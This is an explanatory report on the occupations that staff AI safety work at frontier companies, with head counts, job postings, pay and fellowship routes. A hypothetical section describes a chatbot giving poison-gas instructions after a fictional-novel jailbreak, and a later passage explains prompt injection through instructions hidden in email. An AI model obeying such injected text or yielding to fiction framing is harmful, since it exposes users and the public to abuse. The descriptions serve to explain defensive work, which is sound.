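# Who staffs AI safety work inside companies, and how their backgrounds shape the risks they see

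## What counts as AI safety work inside a company, and who does it?

AI safety is work to stop artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of unintended goals. Much of it happens inside frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies advertise their safety jobs largely to people from older lines of work, or feeder occupations, mainly machine learning research, cybersecurity, and trust and safety (policing abuse on online platforms). They also look for lawyers, compliance officers and specialists in subjects such as biology.

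### Terms

A typical AI safety task is to find out, before a company releases a model, whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. AI security, by contrast, protects AI systems from attackers, along with their data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy). A security team might build the controls that keep an AI agent, a model that can browse, run code and act on a user's behalf, from leaking customer records. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Agent Security* posting describes roughly this work. Companies also keep the two labels apart when recruiting. Anthropic's *Join our team* page lists separate fellowships in "AI Safety" and "AI Security". OpenAI assigns the post in its *Frontier AI Risks Lead* advertisement to AI safety and warns that it is "not a cybersecurity, information security, or corporate security role".

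Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend. An alignment researcher might test whether a model still follows its instructions when a job runs for hours and nobody checks the intermediate steps. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, which may be doing just what that person asked. A misuse investigator might trace a cluster of accounts that use a chatbot to write scam messages. Some failures fit neither category. A medical chatbot can get a dose wrong without anyone intending harm, and perhaps without pursuing the wrong goal.

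Trust and safety is an occupation that developed at online platforms, where staff write and enforce rules against abuse committed by or against users. At an AI company, a trust and safety analyst might read a flagged conversation and decide whether to suspend the account. The Trust & Safety Professional Association observes in *What We Do* that trust and safety professionals lack a set career trajectory or a shared disciplinary approach, so a "trust and safety background" indicates what work someone did but very little about what they studied.

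Responsible AI is company work on the fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability of AI products. A responsible AI specialist might check whether a recruitment tool ranks women below equally qualified men. This work is not sharply separated from safety work. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic as having brought red teams into their responsible AI initiatives. No job title on Anthropic's list contains "responsible AI". The closest openings are for researchers on "Societal Impacts" and a privacy research engineer.

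Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, for instance by rewording a request hundreds of times to get a chatbot to write racist text. Zhang and colleagues trace the practice to American military exercises in the Cold War and, later, to computer security. They note that some AI red teamers look for bugs and security holes while others try to provoke prejudiced or otherwise harmful output, and that red teamers range from permanent employees and contracted experts to volunteers and crowd workers. A penetration tester, or pentester, has the narrower job of breaking into a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. For example, a pentester might get into a coding agent through a flaw in its login system and then write up the steps so that engineers can fix it.

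Each of these tests is based on a threat model, a statement of who or what could cause harm, by what route, and to whom. A threat model can be as simple as "a disgruntled employee could harm the company by copying the model weights and selling them to a rival." According to a summary by the think tank IISD, the International AI Safety Report 2026 recommends threat modelling as a risk management practice, alongside evaluations of dangerous capabilities and incident reporting. The British government commissioned the report as a review of the science. Both security and safety staff use the term, though the threat may be a burglar for the former and the model itself for the latter.

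### The functions of a frontier AI company

Careers pages give the best public view of how companies divide this work, though they don't show whom a company actually hired. OpenAI lists a department for each opening, and its safety roles fall under Alignment, Safety Systems, Model Policy, Intelligence & Investigations, Trust & Safety, Security and Legal. Anthropic's job titles suggest a similar division, as do those at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with separate teams for cyber and autonomous systems, chemical and biological risk, alignment, and red teaming. The table groups the company roles into five functions, with example openings from OpenAI and Anthropic. The last column is inferred from job titles and stated requirements.

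| Function | Example openings | Usual feeder occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Researcher, Alignment; Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science | Machine learning research and engineering |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks; Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy) | Machine learning research, with cybersecurity and biology specialists |
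| Safeguards and usage policy | Child Safety Enforcement Specialist; Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives | Trust and safety, with subject specialists and some cybersecurity |
| Security | Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response; Security Engineer, Offensive Security | Cybersecurity |
| Governance and compliance | Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance; GRC Program Manager, Audit & Controls | Law, audit and programme management |

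Alignment research draws most clearly on machine learning, and for many of these jobs companies expect to hire people with machine learning skills and teach them about safety. For its *Researcher, Alignment* post, OpenAI looks for someone with a PhD or equivalent research experience in computer science, cognitive science or a similar field, who can turn a vague question about a model's behaviour into an experiment. Anthropic likewise describes its alignment work as running machine learning experiments to understand and steer powerful systems. The Google DeepMind team's stated aim is to reduce existential and catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence, but *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires only a computing degree or equivalent experience, three years of software or machine learning work, and experience of working with research teams, with safety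 research listed as a preference. OpenAI tells applicants for an agent safety research job that they need no previous safety or alignment experience.

That is less true of dangerous-capability testing, where staff measure whether a model could help with weapons or hacking, or could act on its own in ways its developers cannot control. OpenAI's team for this, called Preparedness, also works on reducing the risks it measures. For its *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* role, OpenAI looks for two or more years in AI safety in addition to four in research engineering. Google DeepMind prefers candidates with a PhD and publications at machine learning conferences for its *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, DeepMind* role. For its hacking-focused role, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, Anthropic instead lists deep expertise in cybersecurity first, and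 the work includes testing AI systems on real security challenges to compare them with human experts.

Safeguards and usage policy is the most mixed function, covering the rules on what a model may answer, the filters that enforce them, and the people who deal with users who break them. The rule-writers are often subject specialists. For its *Model Policy Manager* post on chemical and biological risk, OpenAI wants strong expertise in chemistry, biology or biosecurity. The investigators are more like platform staff. For its *Technical Abuse Investigator* post, OpenAI seeks at least five years' experience investigating abuse and deep knowledge of two or more fields from a list that includes terrorism, fraud, child exploitation and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads, so that it obeys an outsider). Day-to-day review is a larger operation, and OpenAI's *Operations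 Enablement Program Manager, User Safety & Risk Operations* post involves deciding how much of it to give to software, employees and outsourcing firms.

Companies also hire people from machine learning and security for AI safety work. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* builds defences against misuse, and the qualifications are in developing and testing language models. For another investigator post, OpenAI looks for experience in threat intelligence, incident response or offensive security.

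Security roles have the most clearly defined hiring background. OpenAI wants its *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products* to have at least seven years of experience in penetration testing or a close equivalent, and counts expertise in AI or data science as a bonus. Governance and compliance staff decide, or help others decide, whether a product is fit to release, and keep the evidence for auditors and regulators. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* runs a review that gathers the views of research, product, engineering, legal and policy teams. Lawyers in Legal and governance, risk and compliance (GRC) programme managers in Security handle formal compliance separately.

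Companies don't divide safety work neatly by department. Red teaming, for example, appears in at least three places. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team is part of its Policy organisation, while OpenAI has a cyber red team specialist in Intelligence & Investigations. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) is in "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)", although the company requires experience in penetration testing, red teaming or application security and only prefers a trust and safety background. OpenAI has an Alignment department, but its *Researcher, Misalignment Research* sits in Safety Systems. OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)* covers AI systems that improve AI systems, a subject most people would expect researchers to handle. A person's department is therefore weak evidence of their background, which makes the effects of background harder to study from outside the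 company.

### Companies that only deploy AI

An insurer that buys access to another company's chatbot has far fewer safety tasks. It doesn't train models, so it has no alignment research to do, and it usually has no model weights worth stealing. It still has to check the supplier, control which data reach the model, and take responsibility for what the product tells customers. Security, privacy and legal staff often do this work alongside their existing duties.

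Public evidence for that arrangement is more limited than the evidence about frontier companies. One indirect sign is a job advertisement from Anthropic, a supplier, for a security architect to advise its largest corporate customers. Anthropic tells applicants they will deal with chief information security officers, security architects, compliance officers and technical leaders at big financial institutions and insurers. The advertisement mentions no safety team on the customer's side, but a security adviser would naturally meet security people, and a customer could have a responsible AI group that the adviser never meets.

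### One failure, several descriptions

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a poisonous gas at home, and the chatbot refuses. The user then says that the question is for a novel and that the scene has to be technically exact, and the chatbot gives instructions that would work. The company discovers the conversation the next day. The tasks in the job advertisements make it fairly easy to guess how different employees would describe this case.

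A pentester would call it a vulnerability, because an outsider got around one of the company's controls, the model's refusal, by using a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its restrictions). The pentester would want to know how reliably the jailbreak works, what else it unlocks, and how to block it. The write-up would look like the findings OpenAI expects from its offensive security engineer: steps to reproduce the problem, an assessment of how exploitable it is and how much damage it could do, and a practical fix.

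An alignment researcher would see the same transcript as a failure of training. The developers intended the model to withhold such instructions, but it learned something narrower, perhaps to withhold them only when the request looks sinister. The researcher would vary the framing (a novel, a school lesson, a safety manual), measure how often the model gives the instructions, and try to train the weakness out. The researcher would also want to know whether the fiction fooled the model or whether it recognised the danger and answered anyway, which a pentester has less reason to ask. The second possibility would be more worrying, because it would cast doubt on the model's behaviour in matters unrelated to gas.

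A trust and safety analyst would begin with the user, who appears to have broken the rules. The analyst would call the problem abuse, or misuse in the vocabulary of AI safety, and would check whether this account has asked similar things before, whether there are other accounts like it, and whether the written policy covers fiction. The company could then warn or suspend the user, report them to the police if the threat looks real, and perhaps write a clearer rule. A chemist on the policy team might dispute the premise and point out that the answer contained nothing beyond a school textbook. OpenAI asks prospective model policy managers a version of that question: where does legitimate scientific inquiry end and information that enables misuse begin?

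These descriptions are compatible, and a sensible company would act on all of them, but they lead to different fixes, each incomplete on its own. A filter that catches the novelist's trick doesn't change what the model tends to say when the filter misses. Retraining the model leaves a possible poisoner with an open account. Banning the user doesn't stop others from using the same trick. The sketch exaggerates how separate the occupations are, since Anthropic requires its red team engineer to have experience in both conventional security testing and jailbreaking models.

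People who work on AI risk disagree about which of these problems deserves the effort. One contributor argued on the page of the hiring post *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* that preventing misuse through the company's own service lowers the chance of catastrophe much less than work on misalignment does, partly because a determined abuser could use a stolen or freely downloadable model instead. A fraud investigator might weigh this differently, and so might a pentester, whose job includes preventing such theft. These disagreements could reflect what each occupation has taught its members to see, who chose to join it, or simply the evidence in front of them, so it is unclear whether it matters which of these people a company hires.

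## How many people do this work, and what are companies hiring for?

Outsiders who estimate how many people work on AI safety rely mostly on websites, research papers and the accounts of former staff. Their figures for frontier companies are in the tens per company, but they mainly cover research and leave out much of the safeguards, security and compliance work that the same companies advertise.

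### Head counts

A public list of the field from September 2025 has about 620 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and another 489 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy (two half-time researchers count as one). The same compiler estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers in 2022.

The compiler put 90 of the technical staff, or about one in seven, at frontier AI companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Britain's AI Security Institute alone had 50. Most of the others worked at non-profits, university groups and small specialist firms. Among non-technical staff, the list has 10 people in governance at OpenAI, 10 at Google DeepMind and none at Anthropic, although Anthropic has a policy organisation.

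The compiler included only organisations that focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or contributed significantly to it, found candidates with an AI research tool, and then visited their websites to estimate staff numbers. For the large companies, the compiler used research agendas and publications, and counted only teams working full time on technical safety or on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). That rule excludes many people, including a machine learning engineer who spends two days a week training a model to refuse dangerous requests and, presumably, a fraud investigator who works full time on misuse.

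Several readers told the compiler that the total was too low. An academic in technical safety argued that it counts only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so misses people who do the same work elsewhere. Another reader thought dozens of organisations were missing. A third was surprised by how small the Anthropic and Google DeepMind figures were, and the compiler agreed that both could be underestimates. Other errors inflate the total. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed with 25 people, but one of its own researchers guessed that about a quarter of its work was relevant. Apart Research, a safety research group, is listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. On balance, 620 is probably too low, but we can't tell from the list by how much.

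The columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and described the staffing figures behind the column as a rough estimate. A large airliner seats 300 or 400 people, so the 90 technical researchers at frontier companies would leave most of it empty, while the 1,100 people on the full 2025 list would need about three planes. Olson's comparison therefore describes company researchers better than the whole field. It might not hold for the companies either if the count included their abuse investigators, policy specialists and security engineers.

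### Departures and closed teams

With teams this small, a few resignations matter. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April, said that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate and named ten of those who had left. They included co-founder John Schulman, and Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led the "superalignment" team. OpenAI dissolved that team, which was meant to find ways to control systems more capable than all humans combined, after Leike left.

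These numbers are one former employee's recollection, and Kokotajlo was by then a critic of the company. He also said some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, so we can't infer from a team's closure how much of its work stopped. The 2025 list's figure of 15 technical researchers at OpenAI is close to Kokotajlo's 16. The two counts come from different methods, but together they suggest the group had not grown much in the year after the departures.

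OpenAI closed another small team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. The team's job was to make sure that the company's work benefits humanity. *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog Intelligibberish, reports that it had seven employees and had lasted 16 months. OpenAI moved the team's members to other parts of the company, and its former leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist". The change would lower a count of people on alignment teams by seven without affecting a count of employees. The post adds that Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in the same month.

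On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reported in *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). The three denied leaking anything, and OpenAI said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. If they belonged to the group counted in the 2025 list, they would equal a fifth of the 15 people on it.

Some departures only move people between employers in the field. A Bloomberg headline from February 2026, *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire*, describes one such move. Meta's superintelligence lab recruited three founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that makes security tools for business users of AI, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Virtue AI and the research group of Dawn Song, one of those founders, were both already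 on the 2025 list, so the hires added to Meta's safety and security staff but not to the field's total.

### How the definition changes the total at OpenAI

The narrowest sensible count for OpenAI is the 15 technical researchers on the 2025 list. Adding the list's 10 governance staff makes 25. Neither figure includes AI security, where the company has been recruiting quickly. Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks company workforces, found that OpenAI made 9 hires in counterintelligence (work to catch spies and disloyal insiders) in 2025 and 22 in 2026, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). If all 31 are still at the company, the total rises to 56, nearly four times the narrowest count.

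| People counted at OpenAI | Period | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission Alignment team | Until February 2026 | 7 | Intelligibberish |
| Technical safety researchers | September 2025 | 15 | 2025 field list |
| Staff on AGI safety after the departures | August 2024 | About 16 | Kokotajlo, in Goldman |
| Technical and governance staff | September 2025 | 25 | 2025 field list |
| Staff on AGI safety before the departures | Early 2024 | About 30 | Kokotajlo, in Goldman |
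| Technical, governance and counterintelligence staff | 2025 to 2026 | Up to 56 | 2025 field list plus hires in Ma |

One reason to include the last row is that an investigator who catches an employee copying model weights defends against one of the routes to misuse that safety researchers worry about. Many people would object that the investigator is protecting the company's property, and protects the public only if the thief, or the thief's customer, would have done harm with the model.

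The table still leaves out trust and safety analysts, model policy specialists and product lawyers. Under the wider definition, OpenAI would need only 150 safety staff to reach ten times the narrowest count. That would be one in thirty employees, based on Intelligibberish's figure of about 4,500 in March 2026. The 150 is a guess, but it seems quite plausible for a company with as many safety departments as OpenAI. Claims that 0.3% and 3% of OpenAI's staff work on safety could therefore both be true, under different definitions.

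### What companies are advertising

Demand appears to be growing fast. AI safety vacancies on LinkedIn rose by 91% in twelve months, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a second-hand Ukrainian report from 1 October. It says Dan Shapero, LinkedIn's chief executive, described the trend at the company's Talent Connect conference. The report gives no starting number, so it is unclear how many vacancies were added.

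In an August 2026 press release, LinkedIn said that American job postings in AI had roughly doubled since 2023. Safety postings grew almost as much, by 91%, in one year instead of about three, although the two figures may not cover the same countries. The wider job market was weak. LinkedIn put global hiring 30% below its pre-pandemic level in October, and Burleigh (2026), in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*, reported that American job openings had fallen to a five-month low in August. Postings for "forward-deployed" AI experts, who install AI in customers' businesses, grew much faster than safety postings, rising 226% according to InternetUA.

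Some of the new posts at frontier companies are for specialists in particular dangers. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic was advertising in July 2026 for analysts of nuclear, chemical and biological harm. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has also begun recruiting. It set up an Alignment & Preparedness team in its Seed research unit and sought 10 researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. *TikTok Owner ByteDance Launches Global Hiring Drive for AI Safety Experts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) cites a Chinese newspaper's claim that no other frontier lab in China had a separate safety department.

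Ten researchers would be a small team for a company of ByteDance's size, though that is two-thirds as many as the 2025 list has at OpenAI. Seed also promised them computing capacity comparable to that of the teams building its most advanced models. Head counts don't include computing capacity, but it could matter as much as the number of posts, because researchers can't test a large model properly without it.

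Counterintelligence hiring has the clearest published trend in the security market. Ma reports 9 hires at Anthropic in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, and 16 at Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic's 33 is not far short of the company's 40 technical safety researchers on the 2025 list. The hiring began before the spying scandals of autumn 2026, including the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in a conference room, so those scandals can't have started it.

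Businesses outside the AI industry are recruiting for AI security too. Geller (2026), in *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance*, describes a job tracker from the SANS Institute, a security training company, that lists hundreds of openings for people who can defend a business's AI systems. The posts range from AI governance to running AI tools in security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's systems for attacks. This fits the idea that companies which only deploy AI leave much of its safety to their security departments, but the support is weak because a tracker of security jobs was unlikely to include responsible AI teams.

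Some employers say they can't find enough people. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has 35 staff and advertises salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, says that a lack of talent limits its growth and that it can raise the money it needs. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) repeats these remarks from a Business Insider article. METR had 31 people in the 2025 list, so it seems to have grown by only about four in a year.

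Another explanation, from METR's president, Chris Painter, is that METR's pay is similar to the companies' but doesn't include shares. At a company whose value is rising quickly, shares can be worth more than the salary, so some of the people METR wants may be working for the firms it evaluates. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security consultancy, describes a similar shortage in corporate security. Ma quotes him as saying that demand exceeds the supply of people with relevant experience. His business gives him a commercial interest in the shortage but also a close view of it.

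### Advertised pay

Published salaries vary widely by type of work. Most of the figures below are the top of an advertised range, and most leave out bonuses and shares.

| Post | Employer | Advertised annual pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety post filled in February 2026 | OpenAI | $555,000 | *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire* |
| Highest-paid open posts | METR | Up to $503,000 | 金融界 |
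| Senior global security investigator | OpenAI | $230,400 to $500,000 | 虎嗅网 |
| Threat intelligence engineer | Anthropic | $320,000 to $405,000 | 虎嗅网 |
| Data scientist, safety team | OpenAI | Up to $325,000 | InternetUA |
| Safety enforcement analyst, including child protection | Anthropic | Up to $285,000 | InternetUA |
| Child and family safety policy strategist | Google | Up to $239,000 | InternetUA |
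| Programme manager, integrity and compliance | Meta | Up to $209,000 | InternetUA |

In this small sample, companies offer higher pay to people who investigate spies and insiders than to people who protect children or manage compliance. Part of the gap comes from differences between employers. Anthropic's top salary for an enforcement analyst is well above Google's for a child safety strategist, though the two jobs sound fairly similar. Seniority also matters. OpenAI advertised for an insider risk investigator in early 2024 at $140,000 to $275,000, according to 虎嗅网, and the much better-paid 2026 post asks for far more experience, so we can learn little from the two advertisements about how pay for the same job has changed.

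The top of each of these pay ranges is above the $177,000 that LinkedIn gives as the typical figure in American AI postings, as the top of a range should be. A fair comparison would use the middle of each range or, better, what people actually earn. The sample also leaves out the lowest-paid work, such as outsourced conversation review.

### What job postings leave out

A job posting is much stronger evidence that a company wanted to hire someone than that anyone took the job. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, which tracks OpenAI's job board, showed 749 open roles on 21 August 2026. It listed another 55 as "Filled or pulled", because a posting disappears from the board whether the company has hired someone or given up.

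FirstIn found that OpenAI had been advertising for a researcher in robustness and safety training for 3.2 years, an alignment researcher for 2 years and an application security engineer for 1.9 years. FirstIn's explanation is that the bar is high, the pay is wrong or nobody accepts the job, but OpenAI may also be using a single advertisement to hire one person after another. A count of postings would include one alignment job whether OpenAI had hired nobody in those two years or twenty people. The count can also be too high, because companies sometimes repost an advertisement or list one job separately in several cities.

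It is unclear whether the Revelio figures cover hires or job openings. Ma writes that Anthropic "hired" 33 employees for counterintelligence in 2026, but 虎嗅网 reports the same number with the word 招聘 ("recruitment"), in a way that suggests openings. If they were openings, some may still be unfilled, and the total of 56 for OpenAI above is too high. Some people also join companies without a public advertisement, as the founders of Virtue AI seem to have done at Meta.

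Job titles add another difficulty because "AI safety" has become a broad label. In InternetUA's account of the LinkedIn figures, it covers technical researchers, engineers who reduce risks, analysts and policy specialists. The child protection posts in the pay table would have been ordinary trust and safety jobs at a social network ten years ago. The Next Web's *Nvidia is building an AI safety team* notes that Nvidia's safety listings describe much the same work as a 120-company project to build open-source security tools, so an analyst could reasonably classify them as either safety or security jobs.

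AI safety job postings can increase just because companies change job titles. Suppose a group of companies advertises 100 AI safety jobs and 91 trust and safety jobs one year, and the next year advertises the same 191 jobs, all with "AI safety" in the title. AI safety postings have then risen by 91%, although the total number of jobs advertised hasn't changed. Relabelling could explain some of the increase in LinkedIn's data, but probably not all of it, given the new teams at ByteDance and Nvidia.

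Job postings are least informative about where new staff worked before. A posting can ask for intelligence experience, and the person hired may have spent a career investigating bank fraud. Ma's article is about companies paying "former spooks", but its Revelio figures count people by the job they were hired to do. The article names three former intelligence officials who joined AI companies, but none of them is an example of the investigators and analysts in that count. Paul Nakasone sits on OpenAI's board, and David Cohen and Dave Luber advise Anthropic from an outside council.

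## How do people from each occupation get these jobs?

Machine learning researchers usually reach company safety teams through a doctorate, published papers or a short mentored fellowship. People from security, trust and safety, or a specialism such as nuclear physics mostly need to show experience from their previous occupation. Contract testers often find work through firms that supply data to AI developers. All of these routes are new, since almost no such jobs existed in late 2022, when members of the public began jailbreaking chatbots for fun.

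### Before the job had a title

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of these people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They approached the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees' job titles included penetration tester, machine learning engineer, assistant professor, game designer, artist and "inventory at a weed farm". Eight had PhDs, six had other graduate degrees and nine had a bachelor's degree or had been to college. Two gave high school as their highest education, one was a community college dropout, one was self-taught and one didn't answer.

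The 28 people Inie and colleagues interviewed were a less open group than their job titles suggest. Their employers included Microsoft, Google and Scale AI, a data supplier, and 24 of the 28 were men. The researchers approached twelve practitioners who were not men, but only four agreed to an interview.

A more recent group looks far more uniform. All 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had a computer science background, and 15 were PhD students. Only three came from industry. The interviewers found participants through published datasets and code repositories, which mostly come from academics. This recruiting method could explain the entire difference between the two groups, so the difference doesn't show that the field has closed to artists and farm workers.

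### Machine learning researchers

A researcher with a PhD and several publications can apply directly to a company. Everyone else usually enters through a fellowship, which pays people to do a few months of research under an experienced mentor. The best known is MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a non-profit programme whose mentors come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and smaller research groups. Its next cohort starts in January 2027, and applications for the summer 2027 cohort open on 17 December 2026.

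About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS cohort, and about 120 (roughly 5%) received offers. MATS (2026) reports that a language model first screened out weak applications and scored the rest. About 600 people then applied to individual mentors, who ranked them.

MATS scores applicants for experimental research 50% on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills, according to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* Half of the technical execution score is for machine learning engineering, and the rest is split between software engineering and mathematics. MATS multiplies the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant.

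The multiplier matters a lot to people changing fields. Suppose a machine learning researcher and a marine biologist both score 8 out of 10 on everything. The machine learning researcher's total is 8.0. If MATS classifies the biologist's research as distant, the biologist's total is 6.4, and even perfect marks for technical execution and soft skills would raise it only to 7.4.

There is less evidence that the selection process picks the best researchers. Across three cohorts, scores on CodeSignal, a standard coding test, predicted fairly well who got in but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. Information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. These weak relationships are partly expected, because mentors rated only people who had passed the selection, and those people differed less from one another than the applicants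 did. The ratings are also crude, since mentors who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for everything. Still, the evidence is strong enough to justify the analysis's advice that MATS drop the test or give it less weight.

Many applicants have a doctorate, but most do not. In the cohort before summer 2026, 28% of applicants had a doctorate, 36% a master's degree and 35% a bachelor's. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that among earlier participants, 20% had a doctorate, 40% a master's and 40% a bachelor's. According to MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, two-thirds of the summer 2026 applicants were men, and 8.3% of men and 7.0% of women met the mentors' standard. That difference could easily be due to chance, so most of the imbalance between men and women was already present among the people who applied.

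The four-month Anthropic Fellows Program is even harder to enter. In autumn 2025 it had 32 participants from over 2,000 applications, an acceptance rate of at most 1.6%, according to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic says that fellows don't need a PhD, published papers or machine learning experience, and that successful ones have come from physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity.

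Anthropic's stated openness may not help an inexperienced applicant much. The *Roadmap* post estimates, from anecdotal evidence, that the typical person accepted by a selective full-time fellowship has a first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference or something equivalent. Both accounts can be true, because applicants without papers can apply but must compete against people who have them. The post recommends building up to the selective programmes through short courses and then part-time, unpaid online projects. One of these, SPAR, accepts about 20% of applicants. The move typically takes a year or more, which favours people who can afford to do unpaid research in the evenings.

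Applying also takes time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant reports spending 22 hours applying to MATS, 13 of them on applications to particular mentors, and getting no offer.

People who get into these fellowships often go on to work in AI safety. More than 35% of past Anthropic fellows joined the company full time to work on safety, and MATS says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Constellation reports a figure of over 80% for the first cohort of its Astra Fellowship, a five-month programme in Berkeley. We can't tell from these figures how much the fellowships help, because programmes this selective may admit people who would have found such jobs anyway.

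### Which researchers safety teams want

MATS, which has twice interviewed employers about the people they need, sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda. Connectors come up with new agendas, and Amplifiers manage projects and people or turn technical work into policy. In 2024 MATS found that safety teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI wanted Iterators most, followed by Amplifiers, while safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers most.

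At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical teams still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments. John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, commented that frontier companies now want people closer to a mixture of the two, or at least Iterators with excellent judgement about what to study. These forecasts deserve some caution because MATS had not formally checked how its 2024 findings held up, and it calls the newer report a synthesis of interview impressions.

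The interviews also help explain why the fellowships matter so much. Safety teams have too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they look for people who need little supervision. They rely most on recommendations from colleagues who have worked with the candidate, and a fellowship lets a candidate work with such a colleague for several months.

Some safety staff are product engineers who changed teams within the company, so they don't appear in fellowship statistics. Frontier companies separate safety research from the work of building its results into products. They hire heavily from their own engineers for the product work because it takes years of software experience and knowledge of the company's systems.

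### Security workers

A pentester already knows how to map a system, find a way in, combine several small weaknesses into a serious one and write up the steps. Much of this applies directly to AI products, which have logins, permissions and servers like any other software, though pentesters are less familiar with the model itself.

In ordinary software, a pentester can often trace a flaw to particular lines of code for an engineer to fix. Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well on examples, so there may be no faulty line to find. Fixing one failure can also cause others. MATS's interviewees described having to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, getting facts right or following instructions.

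Model failures are also probabilistic. A broken login form usually fails the same way every time, but a chatbot that picks its words partly at random may refuse a request 99 times and grant it on the 100th. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A pentester who tries once and gets a refusal has learned very little, so a useful report has to give a success rate.

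Prompt injection will look more familiar to pentesters, who know SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a web form and the database runs it. An AI agent that summarises someone's inbox can likewise obey an instruction hidden in an email. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model reads both as text and has no equally dependable way to separate them.

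Several programmes teach this material. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists ARENA, a London bootcamp of four to five weeks that pays for participants' travel and accommodation and publishes its whole curriculum. ARENA expects participants to know Python and some university mathematics, which would exclude some good pentesters. The map also lists an AI Security Bootcamp in San Francisco in January 2027. Heron runs a four-month, mostly remote fellowship in which experienced cybersecurity professionals work in small research teams. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page includes a track in system security. People who want to keep their jobs could take InfoQ's *Online AI Security & Privacy Engineering Cohort*, which takes four hours a week for five weeks and costs $1,470, though it is aimed at senior engineers in regulated industries.

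M3, which Larkin added to the list in November 2026, is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. It came out of a summer residency in Berkeley, where Fernando Smith was building it as a "mentorless matching platform for AI security", according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. A design without mentors would make sense for this group, because senior researchers have little time to supervise, and someone with 15 years in security may need a good problem and collaborators more than a supervisor. M3 is too new to have a record of job outcomes.

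### Trust and safety staff

Many trust and safety workers lost their jobs just as AI companies began to need them. In November 2022, Twitter dismissed about half its staff and Meta announced 11,000 job cuts. ChatGPT came out on November 30. Many of the workers who left platforms may have later joined AI companies, but no professional body appears to have published a survey tracking them, so we don't know how many did.

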